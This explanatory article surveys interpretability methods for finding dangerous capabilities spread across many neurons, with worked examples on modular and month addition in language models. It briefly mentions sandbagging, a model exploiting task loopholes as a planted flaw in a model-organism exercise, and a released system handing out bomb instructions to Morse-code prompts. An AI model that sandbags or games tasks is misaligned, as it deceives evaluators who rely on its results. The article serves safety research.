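# Detecting dangerous capabilities that are distributed across many parts of a neural network

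## What it means for a capability to be spread across a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Training also produces abilities that nobody programmed, such as translation, arithmetic and writing software, and in some cases it gives the model knowledge that would help a person make a weapon or break into a computer system. Developers look for such dangerous capabilities before release, mostly by giving the model tasks and grading its answers.

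Tests of that sort observe behaviour, so they can miss what a model does not show. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a problem that came to light only after the system's release. An obvious remedy is to look inside the model instead. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, hoped that this might allow developers to "characterize what dangerous knowledge the models have". Anthropic has a large research group working on this.

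A component is any part of a network that one can inspect separately. A capability is distributed when many components carry it out together, so that no single component has the capability or is needed for all of it. Dangerous capabilities may be distributed in this way, which would make them harder to find and label than if each were in one place.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this design in a way that suits inspection. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial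 vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights of a finished model stay fixed.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of heads that run in parallel, each of which moves information from one token's stream to another's, often through a channel of only 64 or 128 dimensions. An MLP layer consists of neurons and works on one token at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream. One MLP layer typically has four times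 as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by halfway up a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions have already written to it.

Some models divide their neurons into expert modules and run only a few modules on each input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that neurons specialising in German are of no use on French text, so the model doesn't need to run them there. If only one in k neurons has to run on each input, a model can have k times as many neurons for a similar amount of computation.

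An engineer can find all these parts in the code, but features are harder to locate. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents something recognisable, and its strength on a given input is the dot product of the activations with that direction. Sometimes the direction lines up with a single neuron. This is more likely in MLP layers, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such favoured axes, since rotating it, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same.

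Researchers first studied single neurons and attention heads, which proved disappointing as units of analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, concludes that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural components. Individual neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to span several layers.

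### Having a capability and showing it

A capability is the ability to perform a type of task, whether or not the model currently shows it. A disposition, which much of the literature calls a "propensity", is what a model tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses different curves for the two. More of a capability never hurts, so the chance of success on a task can follow a rising curve, σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is the steepness, and σ is an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. Too much or too little of a disposition such as risk aversion can spoil the result, so the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a hill with the ideal range at the top. Across six families of language models, capabilities and dispositions together predicted success better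 than either did alone.

An inspection that finds no inclination to write malicious code does not show that the model is unable to write it. A user with the right prompt, or a thief with a copy of the weights, may get the model to write it anyway.

"Capability" has no agreed definition. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) sets out several candidates. Under a behavioural definition, a model has a capability over some set of inputs if its answers to them closely match those of a function that does the task. Under another definition, based on internal computations, a model can add if it contains any circuit (a subnetwork that does a particular job) able to perform addition, even if the neurons in that circuit are never active. The review also lists reasons why a low test score is hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, it may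 have failed to pick up on what the user wanted, or safety training may have suppressed the ability without removing it. The model may also be sandbagging, which means performing below its true ability on an evaluation.

The internal definition includes latent capabilities, which a model has but is not using on the input being inspected. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as latent if prompting or steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. This distinction is convenient but probably not sharp, since brief training might either teach a capability or uncover an existing one, and the two can look the same in the model's behavior.

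Activations mostly reflect what a model is doing at the moment, so an inspector can miss capabilities that aren't in use. A model with extensive knowledge of virology may show no trace of it in its activations while generating a cake recipe, even though the knowledge is still in the weights. An inspector must therefore either use inputs that elicit the capability or find a way to read the weights directly.

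### Three features in two dimensions

A space with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles, and in general n dimensions hold n of them. Superposition is the storing of more features than there are dimensions, by using directions that overlap slightly. The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

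The overlap (dot product) between any two of these is −0.5. Suppose only the first feature is present, with strength 1, so the activations are (1, 0). Reading off the three features gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference, or false signals from absent features. A threshold that sets negative numbers to zero removes this interference and leaves the correct values, 1, 0 and 0.

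When two features are present at once, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The threshold changes the −1 to 0, which leaves the correct pair at half strength. When all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works well for features that seldom occur together. Much of the knowledge in a language model plausibly fits this description, because specific topics such as Martin Luther King or the boiling point of ethanol come up in few sentences.

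In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. They trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all of them occurred frequently. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring features in the pentagon overlap by about +0.31. A threshold at zero does not remove this positive interference, so networks in this regime also learned a small negative offset that pushes weak false signals below the threshold. Other networks in the study computed absolute values for more features than they had neurons.

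The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, Elhage and colleagues studied toy networks with invented data, and they said it was very unclear what carries over to real ones. Researchers still dispute to what extent the neurons of full-size models are in superposition.

### Three senses of "distributed"

In the triangle, the first coordinate responds to all three features, so a person who studied only that coordinate would see a mix of all three. Yet each feature is a single direction and is easy to read once that direction is known. This is the mildest sense in which something can be distributed. The feature is one direction that involves many neurons, and it looks spread out only because the inspector is using neurons as axes. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, treats the plain rotated version as trivial,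 since rotating the axes doesn't change the geometry. Superposition adds interference, but the remedy is similar, which is to find the direction instead of studying neurons one by one.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers train on labelled examples to detect a chosen property. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite activations as a short list of active features. A working probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, Olah imagines a network with a separate neuron for every pairing of a colour and a shape. A probe could detect "red" there by adding up the red neurons, although the network has no feature for red.

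Detection gets harder when a capability consists of many separately readable parts that produce it only together. In an example Amodei describes from Anthropic's research, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a feature for Dallas, which triggers one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin". Each part has a plain label, but none can answer the question alone. Olah calls the corresponding arrangement in representations "composition" and regards it as good news for understanding, because one can learn a modest number of parts instead of an exponential number of combinations. However, an inspector looking for dangerous capabilities could label every part correctly and see nothing alarming, because the ability lies in how the parts connect. Detection then requires tracing those connections or switching off parts in groups.

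The third possibility is that the network has no stable parts, and that any list of parts depends as much on how the network is divided as on the network itself. Some results point this way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated the subnetworks that compute a simple logical function (exclusive or) in tiny networks trained on it, and found many perfect circuits and several valid interpretations of any given one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. Each autoencoder had 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared.

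In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the question in small, ordinary language models. The task was to copy from a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C the model should produce D. They ran an automatic circuit search on five models, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others, and found 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated searches under the same conditions. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. They concluded that the search finds one of a family of interchangeable circuits.

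Something similar seems to hold for features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders across many training runs and found that the features that recurred carried most of the useful signal. The features that did not recur still reflected reproducible low-dimensional regions of activation space, which each run had divided differently. On this evidence, there is probably some stable structure, but there is no unique way to divide it into parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that this is normal in the sciences, and that a decomposition should be judged by how well it supports prediction and intervention. The lack of a unique decomposition is a bigger problem when an inspector finds nothing than when they find something, because a different decomposition might have revealed what this one missed.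 Other methods describe the geometry of activity across a whole population of units instead of identifying individual parts, an approach that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) places one level up in complexity.

### Switching parts off and planting things to find

A label for what a component does is a hypothesis, and researchers usually test it by ablation, which means switching off the component to see what the model can no longer do. They may set the component's output to zero, set it to its average, or replace it with the output from another input, and this choice can change which circuit they identify. A related technique, activation patching, swaps activations between two runs of the model. Putting a corrupted activation into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary, while putting a normal activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is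 sufficient.

Distributed capabilities complicate both tests. If two heads can each do a job, removing either one changes nothing, so someone who tests heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. But removing a component that the model needs for everything will destroy the ability under study along with all the others. Results also depend on whether the test keeps whole components or individual connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that measured accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when circuits kept every outgoing connection of the chosen components than when they kept only the connections that the search had selected.

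It is hard to check whether a detection method works on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what the method should find. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice are model organisms. In an exercise that Amodei describes, one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in tasks, and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. However, the flaw was a disposition, and success at finding dispositions does not necessarily carry over to capabilities. A planted trait may also be tidier, and so easier to find, than anything that ordinary training produces.

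### Finding a capability and ruling one out

One good demonstration shows that a capability is present, but certifying that it is absent means making a claim about every input, every prompt and perhaps every small amount of further training. Elicitation, the attempt to bring out a model's full capability by prompting or training, can show presence but has trouble establishing absence. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) accepts this limit for prompts written by people but is more hopeful about prompts optimised using the model's gradients, arguing that a model cannot hide its workings from the process that trained it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* holds that neither prompting nor fine-tuning can rigorously establish absence. This stricter view seems right for now, because an optimiser can get stuck and needs some example of success to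 aim at.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) argued that if researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features" of a model, they could make statements about everything in it, including dangers nobody had thought to test for. It described three routes: training models without superposition, finding the feature directions after training, or combining the two. Sparse autoencoders became the main attempt at the second. By 2025, according to Amodei, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the features found would be about 3% of the total.

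Listing more features may not solve this problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) showed that larger autoencoders find features that smaller ones miss, but that many of the larger ones' features break down into combinations of simpler ones, so the lists were neither complete nor made of basic units. What the lists leave out also affects the model's predictions. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from 16 million features, and its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even a perfect list of features would not include an ability that arises from a combination of harmless ones. Elhage and colleagues had claimed only that enumerating features would be a significant step towards showing that certain circuits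 do not exist.

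## Addition: an ability that no single neuron has

Addition is a useful first case because it is harmless and anyone can check the answers. Researchers have studied it in unusual detail, first in a tiny network trained only to add and then in general language models.

### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got almost all of the others right.

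By studying the weights, they worked out how it did this. Adding modulo 113 is like moving the hand of a clock with 113 hours. Each number is an angle, adding numbers means adding angles, and a sum that passes the top of the clock starts again from zero. The network in effect uses several such clocks, whose hands turn at different speeds. On the clock with frequency k, the number a is at the angle 2πka/113. This network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It adds a and b in three steps:

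1. The embedding (the table that turns each token into a vector) represents a and b by the cosines and sines of their angles at each frequency.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) at each frequency, and add up the scores.

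Every frequency gives its highest score to the right answer. Each also gives high scores to some wrong answers, but those differ between frequencies, so only the right answer scores high on all of them.

This is easy to check on a smaller clock, using 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the right answer is 2. At frequency k, each candidate answer scores cos(2πkd/7), where d is its distance from 2, counted the short way round the clock. For example, 1 and 3 both have d = 1.

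| Distance d | Candidates | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The right answer beats the closest wrong answers by only 0.38 with k = 1 alone, but it beats every wrong answer by 3.5 with all three frequencies. A single frequency would do much worse modulo 113, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998, and a little noise could change the result.

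No single neuron in the network does all this. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Frequency 14 has 44 such neurons. Each of the 433 neurons contributes to one clock, and one clock is not enough to pick out the answer reliably.

Although the ability involves hundreds of neurons, the output weights read almost entirely from ten directions in the 512-dimensional space of neuron activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine of the summed angle at each of five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues tested this by ablation, measuring the loss (the network's prediction error), which was originally about 0.00000024. Removing the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving every answer equal probability. Keeping only those ten directions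 halved the original loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also made the predictions significantly worse, but removing any other frequency did not.

The ability also began to form well before it was visible in the network's behaviour. The network first memorised its training pairs, in about 1,400 passes through the data. It did badly on new pairs until about pass 9,400 and then improved suddenly, a pattern known as grokking. But when Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from the outputs of earlier versions of the network, the damage to its answers on the training pairs grew steadily from about the 1,400-pass version onwards, because the clocks were gradually replacing memorisation. For thousands of passes, a test on new pairs would have suggested that the network could not add, although most of the machinery was already there. However, the researchers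 knew which frequencies to delete only because they had already analysed the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that such measures typically depend on this kind of prior analysis, and that researchers have demonstrated them most completely in studies of grokking.

### A helix and a bag of rules

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

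All three models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on four clocks, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The clock with period 2 distinguishes odd from even, and the one with period 10 gives the last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this representation a generalised helix. It takes nine quantities to describe a number this way, one for the line and a cosine and a sine for each clock.

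"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by changing the first number in a sum, then replacing the activations for the new number with those for the original. Patching in the complete original activations raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix approximation raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions along which the activations vary most and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. The helix did worse than those nine directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the model probably represents something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

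In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn this into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark set all but 4,587 of the model's neurons, about 1%, to their average values, and the model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. They could not isolate the step that multiplies the sines and cosines, so this part of the explanation is still a hypothesis.

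Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already described two of these models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, quite differently. They also studied the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and covered all four arithmetic operations. In the second half of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to perform each operation well. Most of these neurons apply a partial rule. One, for example, fires on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Given 226 − 68, it raises the score of the right answer, 158, but also that of 157. Other neurons respond to an even first number, or to some other pattern. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics", and the model answers with the number that scores highest when their effects are combined.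 An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule.

The effect of ablation depended heavily on how the neurons were grouped. Switching off every neuron that applied one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that fitted the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a chosen prompt lowered accuracy much further. In Pythia-6.9B, 25 neurons per layer were enough to bring it close to zero. On average, more rule neurons applied to the prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the right answer less support.

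The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest, because a neuron that fires whenever the sum ends in 4 applies a partial rule, and its activation is also a wave with a period of 10. They disagree about whether the whole collection of such neurons should be called an "algorithm". Both studies used numbers short enough to be single tokens, and longer sums raise further problems. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes an account of ten-digit addition in which answers tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary.

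It is also unclear how well the tools transfer between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that periodic number representations are universal across language models. But whether linear methods can cleanly separate the numbers depends on the training data, architecture, optimiser and how the model splits text into tokens.

### Swapping a variable between two runs

When we say that certain neurons jointly hold the sum, we are treating the sum as a variable. An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses that variable, which a probe cannot do. It is a form of activation patching in which an explicit algorithm predicts what the network should output after the patch.

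Suppose a network computes (a + b) + c, and the hypothesis is that some part of it holds a + b. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, (1 + 2) + 3, and a source input, (4 + 5) + 6, then copies that part's activations from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the value of a + b in the base run changes from 3 to 9, and the network should answer 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

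*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two neurons in which the obvious swap fails. The network outputs "true" only if both inputs are 1. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get the two neurons' activations, and outputs "true" if the activations add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives activations of −0.34 and 0.94, which add up to 0.60, so the output is "false". The input (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the output is "true".

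The two neurons encode the two inputs jointly, with each activation depending on both inputs. If the first neuron alone held the first input, copying its activation from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run would make the network answer "true". Instead, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers "false". The copy works if the experimenter first undoes the rotation, which turns the activations back into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "true".

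In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds one by training:

1. Propose an algorithm that the network might use, and pick one of its intermediate variables.
2. Choose a layer, and guess how many dimensions the variable takes up.
3. Generate many pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to calculate the answer that each swap should produce.
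4. Keep the network's weights fixed and train only a rotation. For each pair, rotate both sets of activations, swap the chosen dimensions, rotate back and run the rest of the network. Then adjust the rotation so that the network's answers come closer to the algorithm's.
5. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy, preferably on new inputs.

A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to use, which makes the method practical for larger models such as Alpaca.

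Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, which record whether the first pair matches and whether the second does. Using a learned rotation, they found both variables in the first layer with 100% accuracy. Searching through groups of neurons gave a best accuracy of 60%, and the neuron groups closest to the learned rotation reached 73%, where guessing would give 50%. A search restricted to whole neurons would have wrongly suggested that the network did not use this algorithm.

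Their second experiment shows that a perfect score can also be misleading. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. A set of 256 dimensions seemed to represent the relation between two words, such as the fact that "dog" implies "mammal", again with 100% accuracy. But a second rotation split these dimensions almost perfectly into one part for the first word and another for the second. The swaps had therefore transferred information about the two words, and the relation changed only as a result.

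The first step of the procedure, writing down the algorithm, seriously limits its use in finding dangerous capabilities. With addition, the researcher knows the algorithm and can calculate what every swap should do. Nobody can do this for planning a cyberattack or troubleshooting a virology experiment, so there would be no predicted answers to train the rotation on. Researchers can use distributed alignment search to test a suspected mechanism, but not to find an ability that nobody has thought of. Attribution graphs, which trace the influences between features on a single prompt, do not require an algorithm in advance.

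### Twenty-eight neurons that also add months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to locate addition in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month is six months after August. For every task, the search pointed to the MLP in layer 18. Just before this MLP, they could swap the starting month between two runs with almost perfect accuracy, using eight of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. Just after it, the accuracy of that swap fell by about 80 points, and they could swap the answer instead.

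They then looked for neurons in that layer that write strongly into the dimensions holding the answer, and found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting these to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When they kept the 28 and set every other neuron in the layer to zero, accuracy was still 86%.

Even these 28 neurons divide up the work. Each follows a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and neurons that share a period together represent the remainder when the sum is divided by that period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only these two shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, so the model's answers became less precise but stayed close to the right one. The 28 neurons are only part of the ability, because the experiment left all the other layers intact. This is why the number is so much smaller than the thousands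 in the two earlier studies, which counted neurons across many layers.

The model also uses these neurons to answer questions about months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues moved the answer dimensions from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model never answered with a month. In over 60% of cases it gave the plain sum (14 in this example) or that number plus 100. Someone who had labelled these neurons by watching the model do ordinary sums would not have known that it also needed them for dates.

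Llama often gets questions wrong when the answer wraps round the calendar several times, as with twenty months after October. But on the month questions it got wrong, 63% of the swaps still produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases, the model had done the addition but failed to turn the sum into a month.

### When the map does the computing

A rotation can only turn the axes. Interchange interventions do not require the map to be this restrictive, and a network might store a variable in a more complicated way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map may be any reversible function, however complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task can be matched with perfect accuracy to any network that can do the task.

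Two of the assumptions explain why. The activations in every layer still distinguish between all possible inputs, and every layer has some set of activations that leads to each possible output. A complex enough map can therefore recover the inputs from the activations, calculate the variable, and produce new activations that make the network give the required answer. The network then passes the test because of a calculation done by the map.

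The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues applied maps made of small neural networks to the Pythia language models. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The maps reached near-perfect accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. Used this way, the test would indicate that a network has an algorithm for an ability it lacks.

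Limiting the map to rotations or other linear functions restores much of the test's meaning. As one of the Pythia models trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance on the task, whereas the most complex map was almost perfectly accurate from the start. However, a linear map may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly. This drawback may be small, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of such a variable in a pretrained large language model, although researchers have found some in small recurrent networks. A rotation can isolate the clocks used for addition, because each circle lies in a flat plane.

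Another useful limit is to test the maps on new material. When Sutter and colleagues tested their complex maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. Researchers can also report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, and run each map on an untrained network for comparison. Geiger and colleagues made such a comparison in their original study and found that rotations could not produce the desired behaviour in small random networks, but began to succeed when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. Researchers have no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, which is the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper.

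Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked in Llama3.1-8B for a variable that records whether to carry a one, as in 27 + 64 but not 18 + 11. They did not find it using rotations alone, but they did using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two dimensions. Swapping the supposed variable changed the tens digit as predicted. But when they removed those two dimensions, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%.

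They attribute this to the map joining two unrelated directions. One happened to differ between sums with a carry and sums without, and the other could raise or lower the answer by ten. The same kind of map could use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which is not part of addition. They proved that rotations can also create such false variables, under stricter conditions.

After a successful swap, ablation is therefore still needed to check whether the network normally relies on the chosen dimensions. It clearly relies on the 28 neurons in layer 18, since removing them lowers performance by 71 percentage points. There is also independent evidence for these neurons. Directions that Feucht and colleagues had fitted only to ordinary sums also changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours in the predicted way, though only after they amplified the directions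 tenfold.

A small drop after ablation is harder to interpret, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends additional safeguards, such as using separate parts of the network for separate variables and swapping several variables at once. It concludes that these safeguards reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

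## The neurons of Qwen3.6 and the dispute over readable units

Researchers found the 28 addition neurons in Llama because they knew what to look for. An inspector searching for unknown dangers would rather read every neuron in a model without deciding in advance what to look for. For several years most of the field thought this hopeless because so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues had made superposition the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, and it implied that single neurons were the wrong units to read.

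In late 2026 several researchers argued that this was a mistake. The best-known work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata made the general case in an October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports measurements of one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

### What a gated neuron computes

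Many recent models, including Qwen3.6, use gated neurons, which take two weighted sums of the residual stream instead of one and multiply them. In the common SwiGLU design, the activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the current vector in the stream, after some rescaling, and g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights. The neuron then adds a × w to the stream, where w is its fixed output vector. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns every negative number into one between 0 and −0.28. The quantity g · x therefore works as a gate, which lets u · x through when it is positive and nearly blocks it when it is negative. For example:

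| Gate (g · x) | Other sum (u · x) | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 |

With the gate open, a negative activation can be as strong as a positive one, and it makes the neuron subtract w instead of adding it. Looking only at the texts with the highest activations therefore misses half of what such a neuron does. For this reason, Cammarata counts the positive and negative "poles" of a neuron separately. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that separates all four combinations of signs, because these sometimes have quite different functions.

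Small activations can matter too. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* reports that zeroing only the negative inputs to the nonlinear function in a small group of neurons badly damaged the model's grammar. Doing the same to many more neurons outside that group left grammar largely intact.

### Goodfire's measurements

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a model with expert modules. In each layer, the experts it chooses for a token have a total of 4,096 neurons. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

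So at any moment, most expert neurons contribute little to the prediction. But loss is an average over ordinary text, so the cut could badly damage a rare ability without changing the loss much. Tigges and colleagues devote part of their paper to restoring reasoning by bringing back activations in which both sums are negative, which suggests that the cut harmed reasoning more than the 2.9% implies.

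Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier components drove each strong firing of a neuron and which later ones used the result, and grouped similar firings into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. For example, one neuron that responds to Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

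AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model, given only the description, could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a vague description can pass it. If a neuron fired only on the names of nerve agents, the description "chemistry" would separate its passages from random text almost perfectly, but an inspector reading it would not learn that the neuron responds to nerve agents.

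Simulation is harder, because it requires predicting from the description how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Tigges and colleagues switched neurons off and put the simulated activations in their place. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. The descriptions also helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

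Cammarata's essay covers a different model, Qwen3-32B. In a preliminary audit, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

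Earlier audits found neurons much less interpretable. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in a 2023 study, and an OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a less favourable result for an ordinary network. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from the texts that activated them most, then used each description to sort 20 new texts by whether they activated the neuron. Its accuracy was 86.6% for a network designed to have few active neurons at a time, 43% higher than for an ordinary network with the same loss. This implies an accuracy of about 61% for the ordinary network, where guessing gives 50%. Much of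 the gap between 61% and Goodfire's 95% may be due to the use of a weaker describer that ran no experiments, which makes it hard to treat readability as a property of the neurons alone.

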